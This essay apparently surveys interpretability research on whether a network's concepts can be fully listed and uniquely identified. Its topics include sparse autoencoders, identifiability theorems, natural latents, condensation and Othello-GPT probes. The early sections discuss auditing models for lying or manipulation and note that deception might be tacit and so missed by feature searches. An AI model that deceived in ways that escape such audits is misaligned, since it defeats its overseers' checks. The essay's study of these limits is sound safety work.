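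However, this account describes the task, and a trained network may not match it. A network could count ones in a cycle of four: 0, 1, 2, 3, and back to 0. It would give the same answers, and the equivalence would merge 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 because the counts in each pair allow the same continuations. But the network distinguishes the counts in each pair, which would be useful to know for someone adapting it to detect multiples of four. For this network, a two-state account is sufficient and economical but has incomplete coverage.

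The uniqueness also depends on the type of machine. If a machine can follow several paths through its states at once, the same set of strings can have several smallest machines. Language models give every sequence some probability, so researchers have to decide how much probability counts as allowing a continuation. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) nevertheless adapts the equivalence into tests for trained models.

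### Listing every feature and checking each one

Nobody can write down the right states for a large language model, but the hope of a complete inventory has shaped work on AI safety. Elhage and colleagues proposed such an inventory in their paper on superposition, and Olah (2023) explains in *Interpretability Dreams* that developers want to be able to say a model will never lie, or never manipulate its users. These claims cover the worst case on inputs nobody has tried, while ordinary tests measure average performance on a particular distribution of inputs. There are far too many possible inputs to check, but if everything the model does runs through a finite set of features, researchers could search the features for dangerous ones instead. Olah suggests that a complete set might offer "a hook to enumerate over", though he calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

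There may also be too many features to examine one by one. Olah hopes that they form families. Vision networks, for example, often have a group of detectors for the same shape at different angles, and some language models appear to have neurons for a particular token in a particular language. Someone who understands the family and the variable that distinguishes its members doesn't have to study each member. He compares this to a large database, which people can understand from its structure without reading every entry.

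Harmless features can also combine into something harmful. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" may both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Inspecting a dictionary's entries one at a time does not check their combinations, and one dictionary he discusses has 34 million entries, which makes about 578 trillion pairs.

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objects that the plan relies on a *strong feature hypothesis*, the idea that a network's whole computation consists of features that each have their own direction and make sense in isolation. Smith accepts that there is good evidence for the weaker claim that networks represent many interesting things as directions. But finding many such directions doesn't show that the network contains nothing else.

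One of his examples is the counter in a program's loop, which records how many times the program has repeated a step. The counter has a precise role but doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A researcher who tried to label a similar variable in a network from the texts that activate it would probably fail. Lists can also grow without adding understanding. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes using three colours and three shapes. The right list has six entries, but a large enough dictionary could contain nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". The longer list would look more detailed but wouldn't show how the network combines colours and shapes.

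Smith, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, also doubts that a system must explicitly represent everything it knows. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move because a long search through continuations gave it a higher expected value. The program has a variable for the chosen move, but it may have none for the reason that move is better. This knowledge is tacit, meaning it exists only in how the whole system behaves. Smith worries that goals and deception could be tacit too. A bacterium behaves much as if it were trying to maximise its reproductive success, but nobody expects to find that goal explicitly represented inside it.

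These examples don't show that the strong hypothesis is false of language models, and Smith doesn't claim that they do. They matter most to a researcher who wants a guarantee, because failing to find a feature for deception supports a conclusion only if deception would have to show up as a feature. Finding one is informative even if the list of features is incomplete. The examples are also less of a problem for an account that specifies which computations use each concept. Such an account could describe the loop counter by its role and AlphaZero's search as a search, without listing every reason separately.

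### Reading a whole world-model at once

Decoding concepts in bulk would help researchers. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Thane Ruthenis argues that this may be possible for a system's world-model, the part that stores its information about the world. He bases his argument on *internal interfaces*, the stable formats that specialised parts of a system need in order to exchange messages they can both interpret. The facts a planner will need can't be predicted, so it must be able to use any concept in the world-model. Ruthenis infers that all of these concepts will follow a consistent format, and that anyone who worked out the format could read the entire world-model.

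Ruthenis compares this to being handed a pile of programs in an unknown programming language. Working out the language might be as hard as reverse engineering a single program, but the reader could then understand the whole pile. If random changes to machine code had produced the programs, each would have its own structure, and the reader would have to start again with each one. He expects a system's learned habits and rules of thumb to be more like these randomly produced programs.

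If Ruthenis is right, coverage would be a much smaller problem, because the format would let researchers read concepts that nobody had thought to look for. But the evidence he cites is mixed. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered accordingly when asked about the tower, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. A model that kept all its facts about Rome in one place would probably have mentioned it. Ruthenis suggests that researchers may have failed to recognise the unified world-model, or that one forms only in more capable systems. Either could be true, but both make his claim hard to test, because they could explain away almost any negative result.

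Even a shared format would not put the concepts into a single hierarchy. As Ruthenis notes, one can group people by ethnicity, profession or political movement. Each grouping is useful, but nobody could recover the concept "mathematician" from a list of ethnic groups. A complete account of the relations would therefore need several cross-cutting hierarchies.

One commenter on the essay objects that an ontology leaves out goals, so two agents with the same ontology but different purposes would behave very differently. Ruthenis replies that he never claimed otherwise, since knowing what a paperclip is doesn't make anyone want to produce as many as possible. He plans to train a world-model, find the concepts people care about in it, and then build or train a different agent to pursue them. This answers the objection to his plan, but it also implies that an inventory of concepts is not enough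 to predict what an existing system will do.

Chalmers argues that interpreters need propositions as well as concepts, since only a proposition distinguishes "kill humans" from its negation. They also need to know the system's attitude to each proposition, because believing that a war has broken out is very different from having a war as a goal. Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, in which a second system would keep a running record of these attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

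Completeness is a problem here too. Anyone who believes that it is raining is arguably also committed to "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese", and to endless other claims of that form. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, or only the most significant ones. He doesn't think existing methods come close to doing this. Sparse autoencoders might provide a log of active concepts, but researchers would still have to find out how a model combines them into propositions.

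### Whether there is one right answer

Even if an account met all five criteria, a rival might meet them equally well. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem for human language in *Word and Object* (1960). In his example, a linguist studying an untranslated language notices that speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" fits the same occasions, since nobody sees a rabbit without seeing its parts. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but would first have to translate "same". If the phrase translated as "is the same as" instead means "belongs to the same animal as", then "undetached part of a rabbit" still fits the speakers' answers. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

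Interpretability researchers have more evidence than Quine's linguist, who could observe only behaviour. As Chalmers says, they can have nearly complete knowledge of the computation. If a network counts rabbits, they can check whether its counter goes up by one for each animal. A critic could reinterpret the counter too, much as we turned a count of ones into OR and AND, but the rival account gets more complicated with every further computation that uses the concept. Quine's argument leaves open whether this makes the rival account false or merely inconvenient.

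Knowing a network's whole computation may not be enough to determine what its representations refer to. According to a popular view in philosophy, what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Chalmers uses Hilary Putnam's example of Twin Earth, a planet where a different substance looks and behaves exactly like water. The word "water" refers to H₂O here and to the other substance there, even if the speakers are identical inside. Similarly, the representations of two networks with the same weights might refer to different things if the networks' surroundings differ. Chalmers thinks interpreters can avoid the problem for most purposes by using a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

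Concepts may also get their meaning from one another. This view, *holism about meaning*, goes further than saying that all the concepts should be studied together. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) defends it as a picture of how language models represent words. These models place words with similar meanings close together, so two models with different numbers of dimensions could represent the same meanings, as long as each word had the same neighbours in both.

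Dictionary features seem to conflict with this view. If "king" is just the sum of "masculine", "royal" and "leader", it could get its meaning from those parts and not from its neighbours. Grindrod replies that being able to rebuild something from parts doesn't show that the parts carry its meaning. If you print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns will be interchangeable between words, but this reflects the font, not what the words mean.

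Grindrod admits that features are more promising than strips of paper, because people can often interpret them. But the features he examines don't resemble building blocks of meaning. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, the strongest of four notable features responds to "grow" and its other forms, which is hardly simpler than the word itself. An autoencoder can also learn odd categories such as "women's names other than Lily", because it can then use one dictionary entry for Lily instead of two. Grindrod concludes that features don't refute holism, since they can be further points alongside words in the same network of similarities.

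Grindrod's defence requires the features to be countable, and this is its weakest point. There is another direction between any two, so the space itself doesn't provide a list. Grindrod answers that we shouldn't expect a meaningful concept halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems". That seems right for this pair, but it is an intuition about human meanings, and he allows that words such as "tall" may vary continuously. If some of a model's concepts lie along curves or surfaces, its inventory would have to include those shapes, and coverage could not be measured just by counting entries.

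For practical purposes, researchers may not need a single right answer in Quine's sense. Chalmers expects most things to have several good explanations, each useful for something different. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous concept from a model can use either of two rival accounts if both predict the same result for every change that person might make to the model. The smallest machines for the parity task meet this standard because they differ only in the names of their states. The concepts of a trained network may meet it too, depending on what one assumes about the data and how the network encodes it.

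## Theorems on whether concepts are uniquely determined

Statisticians faced the problem of rival concepts long before anyone studied language models. They measure some quantities, assume that a few hidden causes produced them, and try to recover those causes from the measurements alone. Interpretability researchers do much the same when they try to recover a network's concepts from its activations.

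A common assumption is that the hidden causes vary independently, so knowing one doesn't help in guessing another. For example, the size of an object in a photograph might be independent of the brightness of the light. *Independent component analysis* is the search for hidden causes that satisfy this assumption.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the case where the measurements are weighted sums of the causes. If the causes have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, rotating them gives another set of causes that fits equally well. For example, if size and brightness are independent Gaussian quantities with the same spread, their sum and difference are also independent, and more data would not show which pair produced the photographs.

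Other distributions can remove this ambiguity. Suppose the two causes are coin flips, each scored as +1 or −1. If their sum is 2, both are +1 and their difference is 0, but if their sum is 0, their difference is 2 or −2. The sum and the difference are no longer independent, so we can reject them as the hidden causes.

### Why independence is not enough

Few interesting measurements are weighted sums of their causes. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that if the causes can combine in any way, there are always infinitely many solutions, which differ in nontrivial ways.

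It is easy to construct a false solution. For example, height and weight are not independent, because taller people tend to be heavier. But suppose we replace each person's weight with their rank among people of the same height, so that someone heavier than 70% of those people gets 0.7. At every height, these ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so rank is independent of height. Height and rank together still determine the person's exact weight.

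By this standard, the two hidden causes of the data are height and relative weight. But they could equally be weight and relative height, which we get by ranking each person's height among people of the same weight. Neither pair has to match the real causes, such as genes and diet.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that *disentanglement*, training networks to represent each underlying factor separately, is impossible from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the models and the data. For example, one network could store an object's size and brightness, while another could store their sum and difference and undo the mixing when it draws the picture. If size and brightness are independent and Gaussian with the same spread, both networks draw the same range of pictures, and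 each stores a pair of independent numbers.

In the experiments, the training methods produced the statistical properties they were designed to encourage. But there seemed to be no way to identify the well-disentangled networks without labels. Better disentanglement also didn't seem to help networks learn later tasks from fewer examples.

These results show that activations alone don't determine which concepts are right, so it matters whether a sparse autoencoder's assumptions are true of the network. They don't show that the autoencoder must fail.

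### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

Using more information about where the measurements came from can restore uniqueness. Hyvärinen's *Publications* page lists methods that provably recover independent causes from nonlinear mixtures by using how the causes change over time. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) compares classes, and gives conditions under which the classes are diverse enough to determine the hidden concepts. For example, someone who has seen only red apples and green cars can't separate colour from kind of object unless they also see green apples and red cars.

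Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that only a few features are active at once. In the earlier example, a layer with two numbers represents three features: dogs, tax law and chess. If every text is about exactly one of these topics, all the activations lie on three rays from the origin. A dictionary with three entries can rebuild each activation from a single entry only if its entries point along those three rays. The dictionary is then unique, except for the order and scale of its entries.

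The dictionary may no longer be unique when the features are less sparse. If texts mix any two topics in all proportions, the activations fill the whole plane. Any three directions with less than a half-turn between neighbours can then rebuild every activation with at most two active entries, so counting active entries no longer distinguishes the right dictionary from the others.

Sparsity can also favour a wrong dictionary, such as one containing Grindrod's category of women's names other than Lily. If the model has one direction for women's names and another for whatever is special about Lily, more data of the same kind would not correct the mistake, because the model's concepts would violate the method's assumption.

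Roeder and colleagues (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a weaker form of uniqueness without assuming sparsity. For a large family of models that predict labels or other targets, the learned representation is identifiable up to a linear map, meaning multiplication by a fixed matrix.

The last layer of a language model shows how this works. Suppose the model scores each token $t$ by multiplying its final activation $a$ by a vector $u_t$, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. For any two tokens, such as "cat" and "dog",

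$$\log \frac{p(\text{cat})}{p(\text{dog})} = a \cdot (u_{\text{cat}} - u_{\text{dog}})$$

Now suppose a second model, with its own activation $a'$ and token vectors, gives the same probabilities on every text. The right-hand side is then the same in both models for every pair of tokens. If enough pairs have linearly independent differences, these equations determine $a$ from $a'$. The equations are linear, so $a = Aa'$, with the same matrix $A$ for every text.

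The theorem applies in the limit of unlimited data and computing power. In experiments where both were finite, Roeder and colleagues found that learned representations came closer to being linear maps of one another as network capacity and dataset size increased.

### What a linear map leaves undecided

Take a model whose final activation is $(x, y)$ and replace it with $(x + y, y)$. To compensate, replace each token's vector $(p, q)$ with $(p, q - p)$. Every score stays the same, because

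$$(x + y)p + y(q - p) = xp + yq$$

If the old model had "royal" at (1, 0) and "male" at (0, 1), the two directions were at right angles. In the new model they are at (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, even though the two models give the same outputs.

Some facts about concepts stay true after such a change. If a linear probe can read a property from one model, another linear probe can read it from the other. If "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equals "queen" in one model, it does in the other. Months that lie on a circle may end up on an ellipse, but in the same order. However, angles and distances can change, so the outputs don't determine how similar two concepts are or which directions are the concepts.

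Sparsity could fill part of this gap. If a dictionary rebuilds the second model's activations exactly, multiplying its directions by $A$ gives a dictionary that rebuilds the first model's activations with the same entries at the same strengths. So if each model had a unique sparse dictionary, the two dictionaries would match entry by entry, even though the angles between their directions differ. The dictionaries of real models would match only roughly, because the models don't make identical predictions and the dictionaries don't rebuild activations exactly. The argument also covers only the last layer, and most of the computation happens before it.

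### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) approach uniqueness through communication, asking when a person can be sure that one of their concepts has a counterpart in another mind that makes the same predictions. Their work is part of an attempt to make precise the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the conjecture that a wide variety of minds in the same environment will converge on roughly the same concepts.

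Children learn words quickly, which is some evidence that different minds settle on similar concepts. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell imagine a child whose visual input contains a million bits. That input can be divided into $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ possible yes-or-no categories. A child who considered them all equally likely would need about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ bits of evidence to single one out, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. Children often need only a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. People also understand one another, which suggests that they narrow down the meanings in similar ways.

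To find out when agreement is certain, Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. They assign the same probability to every combination of observations, but each may explain the observations with a different latent variable $\Lambda$ (here in the statistical sense, an unobserved quantity). Two conditions matter:

- *Mediation*: once we know $\Lambda$, learning one part of the world is no further help in predicting the other, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
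- *Redundancy*: each part is enough by itself to determine $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The colour of a bicycle satisfies redundancy across small patches of a photograph, to the extent that any patch of the bicycle shows the colour. The temperature of a gas in a closed box approximately satisfies both. We can measure it from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one chunk don't help us predict a distant one.

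The main theorem assumes that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

To prove that naturalness is enough, suppose that Bob's latent has the value $b$, and let $p$ be the probability, given $b$, that Alice's latent has some particular value $v$. Alice's latent equals both $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$, so $p$ is also the probability that both of these equal $v$. Bob's latent satisfies mediation, so the two parts are independent given $b$, and the probability that both equal $v$ is $p \times p$. Therefore $p = p^2$, so $p$ is either 0 or 1. This means that the value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

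For the other direction, suppose Bob uses $X_1$ as his latent. It satisfies mediation, because once we know $X_1$, we can learn nothing more about it from $X_2$. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of $X_1$, and by the same reasoning of $X_2$, which is the redundancy condition. It also follows that if both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so they differ only in labelling.

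### A thousand flips of one coin

Consider 1,000 flips of a coin with an unknown bias (its probability of landing heads), split into halves of 500. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once we know it. Redundancy holds only approximately. The share of heads in one half estimates a bias $p$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/500}$. For a bias near one half, this is

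$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{500}} \approx 0.022$$

One half of the flips might therefore give an estimate of 0.51 and the other 0.48. Neither half determines the bias to two decimal places, so a latent that both determine has to be coarser. Suppose Alice rounds the bias to the nearest tenth. If the coin is fair, each half gives 0.5 about 97% of the time, and both do about 95% of the time. But if the true bias is 0.55, one half will often give 0.5 and the other 0.6.

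Wentworth and Lorell measure such errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. Their example uses two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin and asks which side came up more often in the first batch. If every bias was equally likely at the start, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty left on average, compared with about one bit for someone who has seen neither. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, which make up roughly 6% of the possible coins. In the approximate version of the theorem, the errors in the conditions add up to a bound on the remaining uncertainty. In the example, someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about the majority side.

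Now suppose Bob thinks in terms of how far the coin's centre of mass is from its middle, rather than in probabilities. If this accounts for everything the two halves have in common, it must determine Alice's rounded bias, apart from a small error. Bob's concept may also contain more than Alice's, such as which factory made the coin, and she can't expect to recover that from her own. If Alice is a researcher and Bob is the network she studies, the theorem gives her some reason to look for human concepts inside the network. It doesn't help with coverage of the network's other concepts.

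The result also depends on how the agents divide up the observations. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are single flips, they are correlated through the unknown bias, but heads on one flip leaves both results possible on the other. The only variable that each flip determines on its own is a constant, which can't explain the correlation, so there is no exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into a few large chunks, partly because their error bound grows with the number of parts.

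### Sorting information so that questions are cheap to answer

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of *condensation* starts with how an agent retrieves information. Ordinary compression makes a record as short as possible, but anyone who wants a single fact may have to unpack the whole record. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the alternative with an information desk. Guests arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook with at least one matching tag. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text the clerk fetches. Storage space and the clerk's thinking don't count.

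Suppose a guest asks about fluid flow and the growth of animal populations, which both require differential equations. If the notebooks on fluids and populations each have a chapter on these equations, the clerk carries that chapter twice. The clerk carries less if the chapter has its own notebook, tagged with both subjects, so the shared information becomes a separate concept.

Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives an example small enough to calculate. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen at random from that topic: "cat" or "dog" for animals, "hammer" or "saw" for tools. Altogether this is four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. The table shows how many bits the clerk has to fetch under different filing schemes, including a single notebook for everything:

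| Filing scheme | First word | First two words | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible cost | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Each word in its own notebook | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One notebook for the topic, one for each choice of word | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| As above, but without the first word's tag on the topic notebook | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The single notebook is perfectly compressed, but it makes the clerk carry too much when a guest wants only one word. In the last scheme, the first word's notebook has to repeat the topic, so the clerk sometimes carries the topic twice. Of the four schemes, only the one with a correctly tagged topic notebook reaches the minimum in every column.

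In the probabilistic version of the theory, the notebooks are latent variables. Let $\Lambda_A$ be the latent tagged with the set of questions $A$. The cost of a set of questions $Q$ is

$$\chi(Q) = \sum_{A \text{ overlaps } Q} H(\Lambda_A \mid \text{latents whose tags include all of } A \text{ and more}) \;\geq\; H(X_Q)$$

Here $H$ is the average uncertainty in bits, and $X_Q$ stands for the answers to $Q$. Each latent counts only for the information it adds to the more widely tagged latents, because the clerk fetches those at the same time. The condensation is perfect if the cost equals the lower bound for every set of questions.

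### What two good condensations must share

Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same data must agree, in a sense that Gillen and Chiang (2026) spell out in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*. For any set of tags, the combined contents of all notebooks with at least those tags in one condensation determine the combined contents of all notebooks with at least those tags in the other.

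The clerks' bundles agree, but their individual notebooks can still differ. Suppose one clerk's notebook for the first word records whether the word is in the pair "cat" and "hammer" or the pair "dog" and "saw". The other clerk's notebook records whether it is in the pair "cat" and "saw" or the pair "dog" and "hammer". Both schemes are perfect, since either notebook gives the word once we know the topic. But without the topic, neither notebook helps in guessing what the other contains. The theorem guarantees that the clerks share the topic and the words, but not how they encode the step between them. An interpretability researcher who studied only that step would find two different concepts.

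Perfect condensation is also a demanding condition. Gillen and Chiang explain that it requires every latent to be recoverable from any single answer it contributes to. This is roughly true when the data form tight clusters, since one point shows which cluster it came from and approximately where the cluster's centre is. Demski notes that other data may not have even an approximately perfect condensation.

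*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes a weaker condition, *almost perfect condensation*, which requires only that many observations together reveal a latent. In its example, the latents are the biases of dice, and each observation is the total from rolling two of them. Many totals together reveal the biases, although a single total reveals little about either die. If the sets of observations that different latents affect are distinct enough, two such condensations must match latent by latent. Otherwise, a small set of latents in one condensation determines each latent in the other.

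Eisenstat admits that the dice are artificial and suspects that ordinary scenes will not meet the condition. Suppose one latent gives the rough shape of a tree and another the shape of a branch. An observer who doesn't look near the branch may not know the tree's shape well enough, so the tree is hard to recover independently of the branch. Many everyday concepts overlap at neighbouring scales like this, so assuming that they are distinct may exclude many of the concepts people want to find. Researchers are also still working out how the condition relates to the cost that condensation minimises. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* includes a proof that low costs imply the condition's main requirements, but the converse holds only under a stronger version of one of them.

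### How condensation relates to natural latents

A natural latent can be turned into a condensation by putting the latent in the notebook with every tag and adding one notebook for the details of each observation. Gillen and Chiang show that this condensation is perfect if the natural latent is exact, and that the agreement theorem for natural latents is then a special case of Eisenstat's. They also build a weaker kind of natural latent from any approximate condensation by collecting everything that contributes to more than one observation. It is weaker because recovering it may require all but one of the observations instead of a single one.

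Condensation has the advantage of handling many concepts at once. A natural latent is a single variable for everything that several observations share, whereas a condensation divides the shared information into latents tagged with the observations that share them. One latent might describe a whole story and another only its second sentence. A condensation also keeps the details that belong to only one observation, which a natural latent leaves out. Condensation is closer to a holistic account of an ontology because the tags record some of the relations between concepts.

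For the coin, both theories identify the same concept, its bias. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) explains that when each question is about a single flip, the probabilistic version of condensation introduces the bias as a latent. The version based on written strings does not, because even a very biased flip takes a whole symbol to write down. Grouping several flips into one question fixes this, much as grouping them into halves did for natural latents. Both theories therefore require someone to choose suitable units of observation first.

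### Scoring the features of a language model

Eisenstat's paper contains no algorithm for finding a good condensation, but Kirchner used the cost to score features from small language models. One test used GPT-2 small and 50,000 eight-word openings of children's stories. Kirchner extracted candidate features using a sparse autoencoder, principal component analysis (which finds the directions in which activations vary most), and random directions. Each feature became a yes-or-no concept tagged with the token positions it correlated with. The autoencoder's features scored best and the random directions worst. The autoencoder's top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a".

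The order changed when the model had to recognise which of 50 possible words it was seeing for the second time. The autoencoder's top features each detected a single word, such as "gym" or "pen", and were inactive about 98% of the time. The features from principal component analysis each responded to about a fifth of the words. With only four features allowed, the principal component features carried more information about the word and scored better. Kirchner concludes that the score measures how well a method's assumptions match the structure of the shared concepts. This fits what Locatello and colleagues proved, since an autoencoder that assumes rare yes-or-no features does well or badly depending on whether the concepts have that form.

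The choice of tags mattered too. In the example with animals and tools, the topic correlates with all three words. But a model that predicts words in order can't use the topic to predict the first one, because it has to read that word to learn the topic. If researchers tag concepts by the predictions they affect, they get the last filing scheme in the table, which doesn't get the best score. Condensation is a theory of the structure of the data, and correlations are the right guide to that structure. The right guide to the model's behaviour is effects on predictions, so a good score is limited evidence about how a model uses its concepts.

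Kirchner did not test the agreement theorem itself. One test would be to train two autoencoders from different random starting points and check whether their best-scoring concepts agree as the theorem predicts.

### Whether the theorems cover networks and people

Natural latents guarantee translation only between agents that make the same predictions about the parts of the world in question, though the agents can disagree about everything else. Even two copies of a program can fail to meet this condition exactly. Wentworth and Lorell ran the same clustering program twice, from different starting points, on four measurements of about 150 irises. If we ignore the difference between the two runs' predictions, their theorem limits the uncertainty about one run's cluster labels given the other's to 0.37 bits in one direction and 0.44 in the other. The measured uncertainty was 0.22 bits in both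 directions, out of about 1.57 bits in a label.

That is encouraging, but they could not say how much the difference in predictions might have added to the bound, and their first attempt to include it failed. The 2025 theorem still assumes that predictions agree exactly. A person and a large language model predict text very differently, so the theorem currently guarantees nothing about them.

A more serious problem is that the theorem doesn't show how a network encodes a concept, or that it has formed the concept at all. The redundancy condition only means that $X_1$ contains enough information to work out Alice's latent. A network that merely copied its input would satisfy the theorem, because the input counts as a latent that mediates. The function that extracts Alice's concept could also be extremely complicated, like the flexible alignment maps that matched algorithms to untrained networks.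 Condensation has the same gap, because it doesn't count the work the clerk does once the notebooks are on the desk.

Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect networks to represent natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information that can explain what two observations share, so a network that has to compress information into a narrow layer would benefit from representing the natural latent and discarding the rest. The argument is plausible, but they present it as intuition, not as a theorem. It also wouldn't tell researchers whether to expect a direction, a curve or something else.

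Both theories also need a shared starting point, which is the same parts of the world for natural latents and the same questions for condensation. Wentworth is willing to assume that different minds agree about which things are near each other in space and time. But the parts that matter may not be obvious. When Kirchner used random 12-token stretches of web text, no method found concepts worth sharing between token positions. Web text does contain shared ideas, but they don't occur at fixed positions, and Kirchner suggests that units such as noun phrases or clauses might work better.

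Whether a human concept such as humour corresponds to a natural latent also depends on this choice. If the parts of the world are chunks of gas or patches of a photograph, there may be no natural latent that corresponds to "funny". But if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the reactions of two large audiences to the same joke, how funny people find the joke may be roughly what the reactions share, and either audience's reactions may be enough to estimate it. Human writing contains many such reactions, so a representation of what people find funny can be useful to a language model trained on it, even if the model is never amused. A mind that never observed people would not have this use for the concept, and the theorems about natural latents don't imply that it would have the concept.

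## Small networks trained on worlds whose structure is known

The theorems describe ideal agents, so they leave open what a real network learns. Researchers can study this by training a small network on an artificial world, such as a board game, whose rules and states they know in full. They can then compare the network's concepts with those rules and states.

### Looking for the board in Othello-GPT

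Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc can flip many times in a game, and a move on one side of the board can flip discs on the other.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer (the usual design for language models) on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received each game only as a list of squares and learned to predict the next one. The researchers gave it no information about the board's grid or the flipping of discs. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this, because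 a copy trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, only slightly better than the 27% error rate on an untrained network. But probes with a hidden layer of their own got as few as 1.7% wrong. These more flexible probes still got over 25% wrong on the untrained network, so they seemed to be finding something that Othello-GPT had learned.

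To check whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output was a board with one disc changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 mistakes, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for boards that can't occur in legal play, where the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

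### "Mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white"

The network seemed to store the board in a form that linear probes could not read, which would have been evidence against the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Then the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda noticed a neuron that responded on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colors were reversed. Black usually plays the odd-numbered moves, so in both cases D1 held the opponent's piece ("theirs") and E2 held a piece belonging to the player about to move ("mine").

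Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes with these labels instead. The best accuracy at any layer was:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| With a hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

We can see why the choice of labels matters so much by writing out how they are related:

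| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | black disc | white disc |
| Yours | white disc | black disc |

Suppose the network has one direction for whether a disc belongs to the player to move and another for whose turn it is. A linear probe, which can only add multiples of the two, can't separate black discs from white ones, because each colour occupies two diagonally opposite corners of the table. Separating them again requires XOR, which a probe with a hidden layer can compute, so the first team's probes were probably computing part of the answer themselves. The network doesn't need to represent a disc's colour, since the rules are the same for both players.

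The labels "black" and "white" are natural for someone looking at a board, but they made a simple representation look complicated. Before this result, Chris Olah had predicted that the underlying representation was linear, while Martin Wattenberg, an author of both papers, had expected it to be truly non-linear. The result therefore supported the linear hypothesis in a test that could have counted against it.

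The right labels also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, and the predictions contained 0.10 mistakes on average, about as few as with the original method. When they added the "empty" direction to erase a disc, the average was 0.02.

Even the black-and-white probe's 75% accuracy doesn't show that the network tracks flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reports a baseline that uses which player placed each disc but ignores flips, and it gets 80% of squares right. When squares are labeled "mine" and "yours" instead, the same kind of baseline gets 81% and the linear probe gets 99%, which is evidence that the network does track flips.

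Later work has supported the finding in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the new labels work even for an Othello network with only one layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) finds further support in seven kinds of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5.

### The same board under different rules

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) studied networks that learn two games. In one variant of Othello, a move flips only the outermost two trapped discs, and in another, it deletes the trapped discs. The networks didn't form a separate representation of the board for each game. The researchers could change a network's predictions during a game of a variant by adding probe directions from ordinary Othello to its activations, and this worked almost as well as using the variant's own directions.

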